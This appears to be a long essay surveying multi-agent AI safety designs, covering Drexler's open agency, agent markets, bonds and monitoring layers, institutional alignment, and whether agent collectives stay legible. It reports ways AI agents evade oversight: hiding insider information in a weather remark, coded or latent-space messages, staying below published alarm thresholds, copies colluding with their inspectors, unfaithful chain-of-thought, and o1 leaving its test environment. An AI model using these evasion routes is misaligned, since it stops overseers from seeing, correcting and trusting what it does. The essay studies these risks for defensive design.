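Drexler does not object to unitary agents for narrow tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game. He intends the open agency for long projects that need many skills, such as developing a drug or building a factory. For a battery factory, the roles might work as follows.

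1. *Setting the goal.* The company's board asks for a plant that makes two million batteries a year, costs at most $400 million and opens within three years. It can rewrite this request at any time. A unitary agent would hold the goal internally and might resist a change to it.
2. *Proposing plans.* Several models produce twenty plans with different sites, processes and suppliers. A unitary agent would weigh these alternatives internally, and the board might never learn which ones it had rejected.
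3. *Criticising them.* Other models check the costs, water use, fire risks and permits. They can reject a plan simply because its explanation is poor. A unitary agent would judge its own plans by standards that nobody else could inspect.
4. *Choosing.* The board compares the best four plans. One is cheaper, another creates less traffic near a school, and no single score settles the matter. With a unitary agent, this choice would already have happened inside the system.
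5. *Acting.* One agent applies for permits, another orders machinery and a third schedules the builders, each with its own budget and deadline. A unitary agent would control the money, the contracts and the site together, and could use its control of one to gain more of another.
6. *Monitoring.* Separate agents compare the work with the plan. When the foundations cost more than expected, the board sees the figures and revises the plan. A unitary agent would report on its own progress.

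Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a very capable model could fill any or all of these roles. Safety would therefore have to come from limits on what each agent can see and do in its role. Like the watchers in Kaplan's network, the critics help only if they don't share the planners' blind spots.

People can read the plans in Drexler's proposal, as they can read the steps in Kaplan's log, but the proposal relies on people mainly for a few large decisions. In the 2019 report, Drexler gives a reason to think people could keep making those decisions despite competition. People hand tasks such as guiding missiles and trading shares to machines because those tasks reward speed. Strategic decisions depend more on quality, and a system that could make an excellent one could also give people an excellent set of options to choose from.

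### Advice that does not sell itself

A planning model could still manipulate the board into choosing its plan. Whether training encourages this depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose one plan, described honestly, has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance and is worth $100 million if the company carries it out. A flashier plan is worth only $80 million but has a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. If developers score the model by the results it brings about, the first plan has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the flashier one 0.9 × 80 = 72, so training favours the flashier plan.

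Drexler proposes scoring each plan by its value *if accepted*. The scores are then 100 and 80, and the model can't raise them by making acceptance more likely. An early online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, similarly describes a tool as a system in which finding the answer is separate from deciding how to present it.

The method's arithmetic is sound, but developers can observe results only for the plans that people accepted. They would have to estimate the value of the other plans, and a model could learn to exploit mistakes in those estimates. Drexler also concedes that firms competing for customers may prefer models that give appealing advice, just as false news stories can attract more readers than true ones.

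### Taking an agent apart

Some researchers influenced by Drexler have since asked which parts of an agent can be put in separate systems. They distinguish four features: *goals*, such as wanting a cup of tea; *situational awareness*, such as knowing where the kettle is; *planning capacity*, such as being able to work out that it should go downstairs and boil water; and *implementation capacity*, in this case hands and legs. People already divide these features among themselves in several ways.

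| Arrangement | What the first party keeps | What the second party supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Client and coach | Goals, awareness, implementation | Planning |
| Patient and doctor who prescribes treatment at home | Goals, implementation | Awareness, planning |
| Employer and web designer | Goals, overall planning and awareness | Implementation, with the planning and awareness the job itself needs |
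| Patient in a coma and doctor | Goals | Awareness, planning, implementation |

A coach can help clients pursue ambitions the coach does not share. An AI system might likewise supply plans without having goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it, so planning for a goal does not require holding it. But it may be difficult in practice to train a strong general planner without it acquiring goals of its own.

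*Scaffolding* is the software and rules that reconnect the parts. It determines what information passes between them, in what form and when. In the battery factory, the scaffolding sends the critics' findings to the board and waits for a decision. If a programmer changed it to send the highest-ranked plan straight to the task agents and return their results to the planners, the same parts would form an autonomous agent. Each part could pass its safety test before and after the change, so checking whether people are in control requires inspecting the scaffolding as well.

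Separation also has a drawback, because someone has to tell the planners what the task agents have discovered on the site. Sometimes the plan itself is to learn more, for instance by drilling test holes before choosing the foundations. Planning, awareness and implementation are then so closely connected that they may work much better if developers build them together than if they combine them later.

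### Budgets and misleading plans

Commenters on the 2023 proposal objected that Drexler compares a well-run organisation with a caricature of a unitary agent. A developer could also give a unitary agent a budget and a deadline, or make it write out its plan. Advanced AI systems will probably have several components in any case.

They are right about budgets, though who enforces the limit matters more. If a separate payment system blocks spending above $400 million, the agent cannot lift the limit by deciding to spend more. But a unitary agent with an external payment system, an outside auditor and a board that approves its plans is already close to an open agency. The two designs are therefore ends of a range, and developers can move towards the safer end by separating out one function at a time. Drexler says that merging all the roles would be costly and would not really make the system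 simpler, but he offers no measurements to support this.

A readable plan can also mislead its readers. Drexler argues that a plan must at least be clear enough for other agents to carry out, and he adds only "with caveats" that people may understand it too. A board could understand the instruction "install the supplier's control software" without learning that the software has a fault. Some commenters concluded that overseers would also need to examine the model's internal activity while it was writing the plan. Overseers would then have to understand opaque models, a problem the open agency was supposed to make less pressing.

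Another objection is that people contribute little information by choosing a plan. Selecting one of twenty plans conveys about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) about what the board wants. Selecting one of four billion would convey only about 32 bits, while a twenty-kilobyte plan takes up 160,000, so the models determine nearly all of the detail. A few bits can still matter a great deal, for example if they decide whether the factory stands beside a school, and the board also writes the goal and revises the plan. But the calculation suggests that people should give feedback on successive drafts as well as choosing the final plan. It doesn't measure how well people judge the plans they read, which is an empirical question.

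### Why users might want full agents

*Tool AI* is an older proposal in which AI systems only provide information, and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems will be less intelligent and less valuable than *agent AIs*, which learn by acting. Even answering a question well involves choices, such as which data to look at next and when to stop calculating. A system that learns to make these choices should outperform one that cannot. Waiting for people is also slow. If a job takes 600 actions and a person spends two minutes approving each one, the approvals alone take twenty hours.

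This argument is stronger against tool AI than against the open agency, because Drexler's task agents do act, and the board approves a plan instead of 600 separate actions. The open agency still has difficulty when the work does not go as planned. If an agent finds rock under the site, it can redesign the foundations at once or wait for the planners, the critics and the board. Each delay gives the company a reason to let the agent do more of the planning itself.

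The planners might also recommend letting an AI run the project. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, points out that someone who asks an AI for the best plan has one unusually powerful resource, the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. An honest planner would recommend this openly, and the board could refuse. But the board might accept, because the plan really would be faster.

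*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The incident shows that an agent may cross a boundary to finish a bounded task, and the open agency depends on such boundaries. It is not evidence of a long-term plan, because the model was pursuing the task it had been given.

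Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, accepts that AI services will exceed human ability in many areas before any single system does so in all of them. He expects the services to converge later into something like a single goal-directed agent. If he is right, Drexler's model is a good description of the earlier period but a poor one of the most dangerous period.

### What happened after 2019 and 2023

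Drexler expected services for translation, aircraft design and computer security to run on largely distinct systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, says that he overlooked *foundation models*, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One reply to that post went further and claimed that the trend was towards a single huge system that acts as a unit. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems, but argued that general models make specialised roles easier to fill, which is consistent with his distinction between roles and competence. Using general models removes one protection that the 2019 report seemed to offer, because a program that can only translate is unable to take over a factory, while a general model in the role of translator might have the skills to try.

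Drexler's forecast about demand has been less accurate. In 2023 he described language models as text generators that do not seek goals, and called agents built from them "opaque, unitary, and perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI. By 2026 the leading companies were selling such agents, which often plan a task, carry it out and check the result in one loop. Customers evidently found value in combining the roles that he wanted to separate.

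Much of his structure remains around the loop. Users still supply the goal as a prompt, many jobs end when the task ends, and developers often mix fixed procedures with free choice by the agent. AI Engineer's *Agent Engineering*, a guide for software developers, describes a procedure for handling computer failures that hands the investigation to an agent and requires a structured finding before it continues. The agent can also call a fixed diagnostic routine. This is a small open agency with a small unitary agent inside it. The pattern's popularity is evidence that it is practical, but developers may have chosen it for reliability or cost, so we can't infer that it would restrain an agent that worked against its users.

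Drexler still holds his view of goals. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that our intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved, and that AI arises differently. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), he now also treats AI as an ecology of many systems and asks what institutions people will need to direct it.

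## Markets and institutions shared by people and AI agents

Drexler was interested in institutions before he developed his services model. In 1988 he and Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, proposed that programs should trade with each other like firms in a market. Miller and others later built on this idea to argue that the safety of a society of powerful agents depends more on the rules for how the agents deal with each other than on what any one of them wants. A greedy baker is tolerable because he can get money only by selling bread that people want. On this view, an AI with selfish or strange goals could be tolerable for the same reason.

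### Programs that pay rent

Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) calls its approach *agoric*, after the Greek word for marketplace. In this approach, processor time and storage space have owners, who charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to the programs or people it serves, and may add a royalty for its author. If one person owns both the machine and the programs, the money only circulates inside the machine, but the prices still carry information.

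A program that often needs the result of the same calculation can store the result and pay rent for the space, or repeat the calculation each time. If the calculation costs two cents and the program needs the result thirty times an hour, storage is worth up to sixty cents an hour. If scarcity raises the rent above that, the program gives up the space. No central scheduler needs information about what the program does, whereas Hearsay-II's scheduler had to estimate the value of every waiting action. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) applies the same idea to processor time, which programs buy at auction.

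A market also needs rules against theft and force. A companion paper, Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), compares markets with biological ecosystems. Both reward success, but a market suppresses force, so its members succeed by being useful to each other. Human law can only punish people who break such rules, while a computer system can make some violations impossible. Under *capability security*, a program can contact another only if it created that program or received access from its own creator or from a program that already had it. Even a very clever program cannot read the payroll if it has never obtained access to it.

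Miller and Drexler wanted efficient computers and reusable software, and they did not present the design as protection against dangerous AI. They expected people to take part as customers and as workers whom programs could hire for problems that need human insight. They suggested that human society as a whole was the most intelligent system known. It has no goals of its own, but it can achieve a far wider range of individuals' goals than any one person could.

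### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) apply this idea to AI in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They describe civilisation as a network of people, institutions and machines that make requests of each other, and argue that it is already a superintelligence. Civilisation has no utility function, but it tends to develop in certain directions. People normally make a voluntary deal only if they expect to gain from it, so such deals tend to be *Pareto improvements*, changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

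Peterson and colleagues say that civilisation follows this tendency imperfectly. One reason is that deals affect outsiders. A factory and its customers may both gain from a sale while the neighbours breathe the smoke, so voluntary dealing needs further rules to protect people outside the deal.

Many safety researchers had hoped to give the first superintelligent AI the right goal. Peterson and colleagues consider this a search for a perfect dictator that would require answering moral questions philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. They argue that designers with enough control over an AI to choose its goal also have enough control to stop it from taking over. In their view, designers should use that control to release many AIs that serve different owners, none of which could dominate. This conclusion does not quite follow, because a company may be able to shape its own AI without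 being able to keep its rivals' AIs in balance.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, restates the case and adds a military reason to avoid a single dominant AI. A government that expects a rival to gain one soon has a reason to attack first. This danger exists even if such an AI is impossible, as long as governments believe a rival could build it.

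Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, also regards corporations, democracies and religions as existing superintelligences. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable. He gave the example of Japanese factories, where workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process could improve their own step in it. Weyl relies on people to correct the system continually, whereas Peterson and colleagues' framework of voluntary exchange could in principle keep running with AIs doing most of the trading.

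### Safeguards that can each fail

Peterson and colleagues use the American Constitution as their main model. Its framers had to create a powerful institution out of people they did not fully trust, and they aimed to prevent tyranny more than to achieve an ideal government. Peterson and colleagues likewise recommend avoiding the worst outcomes from AI before trying to reach the best one.

Two constitutional principles carry over directly. *Least privilege* means an agent has only the powers its job requires. *Divided powers* means no agent controls every step of an important action. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy medicines. Under least privilege, the agent can order from approved suppliers up to a monthly limit, but it cannot read patients' records or add a supplier to the list. Under divided powers, a second agent that answers to the finance department makes the payment after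 a pharmacist confirms the delivery. The buying agent cannot steal by inventing an order unless it deceives or recruits the others. These checks may delay an urgent order, but Foresight Institute considers such friction a useful part of the design.

Peterson and colleagues list six ways in which someone who makes a request can keep the agent's decisions in line with it.

| Technique | Use in the hospital |
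|---|---|
| Select the agent | Choose one with a good record of buying medicines |
| Inspect its internals | Examine its program for faults before using it |
| Limit its actions | Let it order only from approved suppliers |
| Explain the request | State that safety matters more than a low price |
| Reward cooperation | Pay its owner more for reliable deliveries |
| Monitor the effects | Compare prices and quality with those at other hospitals |

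Each technique has gaps that others can fill. Limits on the agent's actions cannot stop it from favouring an approved supplier that bribes the agent's owner, because choosing among suppliers is its job. Comparing the supplier's prices with what other hospitals pay may reveal the favouritism. Peterson and colleagues therefore describe the whole arrangement as strong despite its "individually breakable parts".

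### A general intelligence made of many agents

These arguments assume that someone might build a dominant AI on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that can do any task people routinely do, may instead first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this *patchwork AGI*. Their example is a financial analysis that four AI agents produce together, much like the company report described earlier.

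Their main reason is that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialised agents and connect them. Shared communication standards make this easier. Drexler described networks of services as a design that developers could choose, but a patchwork AGI could form without anyone intending it. It might form suddenly if someone introduced an agent much better at distributing tasks.

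Part of the argument is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Newer models can complete longer tasks, and more capable individual models rely less on the skills of others. The cost argument still holds, because using a model that can do everything may be wasteful for simple work.

People could have very different roles in such a network. Tomašev and colleagues expect them mainly to coordinate agents and verify results in a mature agent economy. But agents could also hire people to supply missing abilities. They might pay a chemist to prepare a sample and a courier to deliver it, without telling either what the project was for. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. The involvement of the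 chemist and the courier would give humanity no control over the project.

A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because there is no single system to test and it may emerge gradually. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems their members cannot solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general ability. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable, closely connected clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core". Such a map may soon be out of date, since agents can delete, copy and replace themselves.

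### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose running agent economies inside a *sandbox*, a controlled environment with limited connections to the internet, banks and other outside systems. They add four layers of protection.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful conduct costly or impossible | Identities tied to legal owners, permanent records, bonds, automatic halts when activity surges |
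| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Reliable shutdown, resistance to malicious instructions |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find dangers that the rules did not anticipate | Trained human overseers, simulated attacks, searches for intelligence cores |
| Regulation | Supply authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

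If each of the four layers misses one dangerous action in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all of them when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same actions. Tomašev and colleagues state that the layers work well together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That may be hard to achieve, because several of the defences would rely on AI systems to judge other AI systems.

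The bond is one of these defences. Suppose an agent offers to move a hospital's patient records to a new computer system, and it could save its owner $20,000 by skipping the security tests.

1. *Deposit.* Before the agent may accept the job, it places a bond with a third party.
2. *Work.* A permanent record links the agent's actions to its identity, and its identity to its legal owner.
3. *Judgement.* An independent AI overseer decides whether the agent acted maliciously or negligently.
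4. *Outcome.* If it did, the bond goes to the hospital or an insurance pool. Otherwise the agent gets it back.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for deterrence, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* is the loss that follows detection and Δπ is the gain from misconduct. We can use this condition to set the bond. If skipping tests gains $20,000 and the overseer catches a quarter of skipped tests, the bond must be at least $20,000 / 0.25 = $80,000.

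The overseer will also punish some honest agents by mistake. Suppose it takes the bond in 1 per cent of honest jobs. Skipping the tests then raises the chance of losing the bond by only 24 percentage points, from 1 to 25 per cent, so the bond must be at least $20,000 / 0.24, or about $83,300. An honest agent loses an average of $833 a job to these mistakes and will probably add that to its price. If the overseer punished honest and dishonest agents equally often, no bond, however large, would deter misconduct.

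A correctly set bond matches the agent's gain, which may be far smaller than the harm, so $83,300 would cover little of the hospital's losses from a large leak. Bonds work best against agents whose owners want profit, because an agent that wanted the records themselves might willingly forfeit the money.

Some of the proposed charges do not require proof of misconduct. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database could pay a fee that rises with the text's similarity to existing entries, since duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are sometimes useful, so each setting would need its own measure of what information is worth.

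### Too many actions for people to check

Tomašev and colleagues want people to verify agents' code, payments and messages before they affect the outside world. They doubt this will be enough, because a very capable system might manipulate the people who check it or produce more actions than they can examine.

If agents take a million actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all would take about 16,700 hours a day, or the working day of nearly 2,100 people. Checking a random 1 per cent would take about 21 people. But if those checks are the only way to catch misconduct, and the checkers never make a mistake, the bond in the hospital example would have to rise to $2 million. Sampling saves labour but requires much larger penalties, which could keep small firms out of the market.

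Tomašev and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the monitoring, perhaps with weaker AIs overseeing stronger ones. They say researchers need to learn more about whether this is safe as the stronger systems approach AGI. They also recommend keeping some alarm thresholds secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a published limit.

Safety checks may also make a careful agent slower and more expensive than a careless one, so buyers who cannot tell which is safer will choose the careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. They also warn that the market needs some central controls, such as a register of identities and the power to halt trading. A company, a government or the agents themselves might take over these controls and use them against everyone else.

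### Courts and legislatures for agents

Several proposals from 2026 borrow from government as well as from markets. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that training each model on human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child, and cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment*, which relies on lasting roles and rules. A courtroom can keep working when the judge changes, because everyone knows what a judge must do. Under their proposal, a government's AI could audit a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether the government's risk assessments were lawful. People would hold some of the roles, and no institution would regulate itself.

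The courtroom analogy is weaker when the same model fills several roles, because the agents in those roles may share blind spots. Drexler's planners and critics might have the same problem.

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which the same agent plans its work, carries it out and judges the result. He proposes dividing these powers among separate branches. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) develop this idea for agents with different owners, using *smart contracts*, which are programs on a shared public ledger that carry out an agreement automatically.

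1. *Agents make the rules.* At least five agents sponsor a plan for dividing the job. After a debate, every participating agent ranks the competing plans, with one vote each.
2. *Software enforces them.* A program checks the winning plan's budget, feasibility, separation of powers and internal consistency, and another turns it into a smart contract. Agents then bid for the tasks, and software records and checks their work.
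3. *People judge.* A panel of at least five people can freeze an agent, change the basic rules or impose a penalty. The penalty falls on the agent's human owner.

Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole economy will serve human intentions. This does not follow when owners' interests conflict with other people's. Two firms' agents could serve their owners faithfully by keeping prices high at customers' expense. The four automatic checks on a plan would not catch this, so protection would depend on the basic rules that people write and on the panel, whose competence the design does not guarantee.

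Donnat (2026), in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, asks how open an agent economy should be to the human one. She describes six gates between them: legal standing, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. Regulators could open each gate only to agents with certain verified properties. The risk depends on which gates are open together and what the agent can do without permission. For example, an agent that can sell translations, hold the earnings and rent computers could pay for more copies of itself. Closing any one of those three gates would prevent this. Donnat warns that if companies and institutions each separately allow a little more access, the economy may become more open than any of them intended.

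### What exists and what people have simulated

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes a market for computing power at Google, in which users bid for long-term shares of the company's computers and a simulated auction sets uniform prices. This example supports Miller and Drexler's claim that prices can guide the use of computers. But the bidders were users within one company, so the example doesn't test whether a market can restrain hostile AI agents.

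Some of the security foundations exist too. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of security. Such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. They also discuss The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum ledger. An attacker exploited a bad rule in the contract and took about $60 million, even though Ethereum itself worked as designed. Ethereum's community then changed the ledger's software to undo the theft. Peterson and colleagues regard this as a terrible precedent, because it showed that people could override the rules afterwards. But it also suggests why a society might want to keep that power, since the victims had no remedy under the automatic rules.

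Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a simulated market where two firms run by AI agents repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no added rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and enforcement by software. The software looked for signs of collusion in public market data and issued warnings, then fines, and finally suspensions, though firms could recover their good standing.

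Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs (45) without added rules and 5.6 per cent (5) with enforcement. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that rules with consequences can change agents' conduct where instructions fail. Enforcement reduced collusion but did not end it. The average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means moderate collusion. Agents under enforcement also received a notice of their status and possible penalties each round, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. Detection was also unusually easy, because the researchers could calculate how the firms would have behaved without colluding.

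The larger designs remain proposals. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development. Evans and colleagues offer an essay, and Donnat offers a conceptual framework. Ruan's main case study, on payments between countries, is a worked-out design rather than a deployed system, and his organisation has its own digital token to promote. Ruan and Zhang describe a planned experiment with 200 agents but had not yet chosen its main AI model. Its human judges would all be simulated, so even a good result would not show how well people do that job.

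### Institutions without shame

Foresight Institute raises a serious objection to its own position. No contract covers every situation, so human cooperation also relies on shared customs. People often hold back from betraying others because they expect disapproval and feel shame at the thought. They are also fairly bad at hiding their motives. AI agents may feel no shame and may be far better at deception. The chapter describes an experiment in which one AI concealed insider information about a company in a remark about the weather, and another AI decoded it.

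Human institutions also depend on physical limits, such as the fact that voters cannot copy themselves. In AgentCity, each agent has one vote and must pay a deposit to register, but a rich owner could still gain extra votes by paying to register more agents. Peterson and colleagues point out that civilisation has already survived powerful corporations and states, but those organisations consist of people, who can refuse an order, tell a journalist or resign.

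AI agents could offer assurances that people cannot. Two agents with open code could each inspect the other's program and prove that it will keep a promise, such as releasing its half of a project as soon as the other half arrives. This is convincing for short programs, but much less so for large models, whose behaviour developers cannot reliably predict. It would be safer to have a short, verified program control the exchange while the model does the project work.

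Another reply, from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, is that agents do not need shame if they respond to penalties. This requires a penalty that matters to the agent and a detector that the agent cannot fool. The weather experiment gives reason to doubt the second requirement.

The proponents rely most on mutual checks. If each agent is small compared with all the others combined, it needs their cooperation to reach its goals, so it has a reason to preserve the rules. Foresight Institute accepts that this reason could disappear if one agent grew to rival the rest of the world. It also warns that AIs might cooperate with each other better than people can, by making commitments they cannot break, and that many small agents could then act together like one large one.

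People would also need to remain worth dealing with. Foresight Institute appeals to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can draft 100 contracts or inspect 10 houses in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or inspect one house. To inspect one house, the AI gives up drafting ten contracts, while the person gives up only one, so both can gain if the person inspects houses and the AI drafts contracts. The person might still not earn enough to live on, and the reasoning applies only if the AI has to trade for what it wants and cannot take it.

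Foresight Institute blames people's cruelty to animals on the lack of a framework for voluntary dealings between species. But animals could not make people accept such a framework, and people had little to gain by creating one. If AIs become much stronger than people, enforceable rules that protect people will have to be in place before that happens.

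## The case that a group of agents is no safer than one

One reason to doubt that a collective system is safer than a unitary agent is the Foresight Institute's worry that many small agents could act together like one large one. Sceptics also argue that readable messages may hide the reasoning behind them, that agents which each serve their owners well can cause a disaster together, and that a system can be less of an agent without being safe. These arguments are independent, so a good answer to one does not address the others.

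In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who expected Drexler's services to converge into something like one agent, considers groups of AIs. He expects developers who train a generally intelligent AI to copy it many times to get more work out of it, and to connect the copies so they can share what they learn. He calls the result a *collective AGI*. Unlike Drexler's services, its members have similar abilities, can each fill many roles and may each have large-scale goals. Ngo points out that the human threat to chimpanzees as a species came from millions of people learning from one another, and never from any single person.

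For a fair comparison, Ngo considers a collective of agents and a single AGI that can do as much high-level work, such as scientific research, as the whole collective. He thinks the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members. He finds it much less clear which kind of system is preferable for any given training method.

### Copies that may act as one

Agents can check each other only if there is more than one of them. A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a real division between one AI and many. Some cases are clear, but in others the answer depends on the definition used. Two running AIs may be identical, may share a network but have different memories, may run different networks trained from a common ancestor, or may run networks with nothing in common.

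If the buying and paying agents in the earlier hospital example run on the same model and share a memory, a forged delivery note in that memory misleads both. With separate memories, the paying agent may never see the note, but it probably still misses the same kinds of errors as the buying agent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a shared failure can look just like successful checking, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion.

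Copies may also cooperate without communicating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a player facing a near-copy of itself might choose to cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice. This would be welcome between two companies' agents in a dispute, but the same reasoning might lead an agent and its inspector to stay silent about a fault, each expecting the other to do the same.

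The best reply is that safety depends on how separate the agents are, not on how many there are. The commenter on Ngo's essay offered two tests of separateness. One is whether the AIs have different ultimate goals, so that each has some reason to outwit the other. The other is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would carry on pursuing goals. Two copies with the same goal fail the first test and pass the second, so a designer has to say which kind of separateness a safeguard needs. A payment program that refuses any order without a pharmacist's confirmation works even if the two hospital agents are one agent in every sense, because the pharmacist is not a copy of them. An AI reviewer meant to catch the buyer's mistakes must differ from the buyer in its training or information. The better designs are still justified under this reply, but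 it makes a large concession, since a thousand copies with a shared memory gain no safety from their number.

Separateness also has drawbacks. Ngo sees flexibility as the main structural difference. A group needs rules for working together, such as the format of a debate, and good rules help solve the problem. People can change those rules much more easily than they can rearrange the parts of a single network. But the agents can change them too, and might drop a check that slows them down. A group is also harder to retrain. When its performance improves or worsens, developers may not know which member was responsible. An agent that starts to learn a new skill can get in the others' way, and the resulting fall in reward trains it to stop trying.

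*Agency* is how strongly a system pursues goals of its own. Ngo expects a collective to have less of it than an equally intelligent single AGI, because the collective's members pursue different goals. Copies of one model are the least likely to differ in their goals. Ngo adds that competition between members could make the group as a whole more dangerous, just as competition between companies has made people more dangerous to chimpanzees.

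### Messages that people can read

Ngo's clearest hope for collectives is that they will be more *interpretable*, meaning that people can better understand what happens inside them. Separate agents need a common language to communicate, rather than the private codes that the parts of a single network may develop. Developers could also limit how much the agents communicate, so that people have less to read. Kaplan's claim that an auditable network of agents makes up for the opacity of each agent also depends on people being able to understand this communication.

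Limiting how much agents can send each other can make their messages either easier or harder to oversee. If agents have one vital bit of information and gigabytes of marginally useful data, a one-bit limit forces them to send the vital bit, and overseers know that it matters. But tight limits also reward compression, and well-compressed text looks like noise to anyone without the key. Suppose two agents have numbered 1,024 possible findings. They can identify any finding with ten bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, but an overseer who intercepts 1011001110 without the list can't tell which finding it refers to.

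Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game in which one AI agent described one of ten pictures and another had to pick it out. When descriptions were limited to a single word, GPT-4o made up words such as "Surfdog" and "blorple" for between 14 and 64 per cent of them, depending on the set of pictures. When two words were allowed, it almost stopped. Another model, Qwen2-VL, never invented any. So only the tightest limit produced much private vocabulary, and only in some models. The researchers also told agents to hide their meaning from an observer. Two GPT-4o agents that had not agreed on a code still found the right flag up to 71 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. They did much better than pairs of different models, which again suggests that copies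 have an advantage an outside overseer lacks.

Agents have a practical reason to stop using ordinary language, because shorter messages cost less. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to condense documents without keeping them readable for humans. The models produced a mixture of symbols, abbreviations and several languages that was 27.9 per cent of the original length and kept 99.5 per cent of the meaning by the researchers' measure. University students answered questions about these texts less accurately than about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. Models from other companies could often read the texts too, although accuracy fell by a quarter for some pairings of writer and reader. Overseers could therefore use an independent model to translate, but they would have to trust its translations.

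Other researchers have agents communicate without words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent passes another its *hidden states*, the numbers inside its network, instead of text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether such messages carry real content by removing or swapping them, and finds that the receiving agent's answers change in the predicted direction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the trade-off: agents gain a far faster channel than human language, but third parties can no longer follow the exchange.

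Reasoning written in plain English may also fail to show how a model reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anthropic distinguishes the *legibility* of this reasoning, whether people can understand it, from its *faithfulness*, whether it describes what actually produced the answer. A common test of faithfulness slips a hint into the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason mention such hints less than 20 per cent of the time when they use them.

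Readers also struggle to tell which written steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by restarting a model many times from just before and just after the step, and comparing how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked itself for errors in two sentences that looked almost alike, but the first made no difference and the second raised the probability of that answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges that read the reasoning found the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed.

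Jia and Mu took a model's reasoning that had led to a correct answer, inserted a wrong step and made the model continue from there. With Google's small Gemma-2-9B model, the wrong step led to a wrong answer in 4 per cent of cases in school mathematics, 22 per cent in general knowledge and 41 per cent in hard reasoning. The text therefore had more influence on hard problems than on easy ones, where the model often reached the right answer regardless of it. That influence makes the text more worth reading, but it also means that an error in one agent's work can mislead the next agent.

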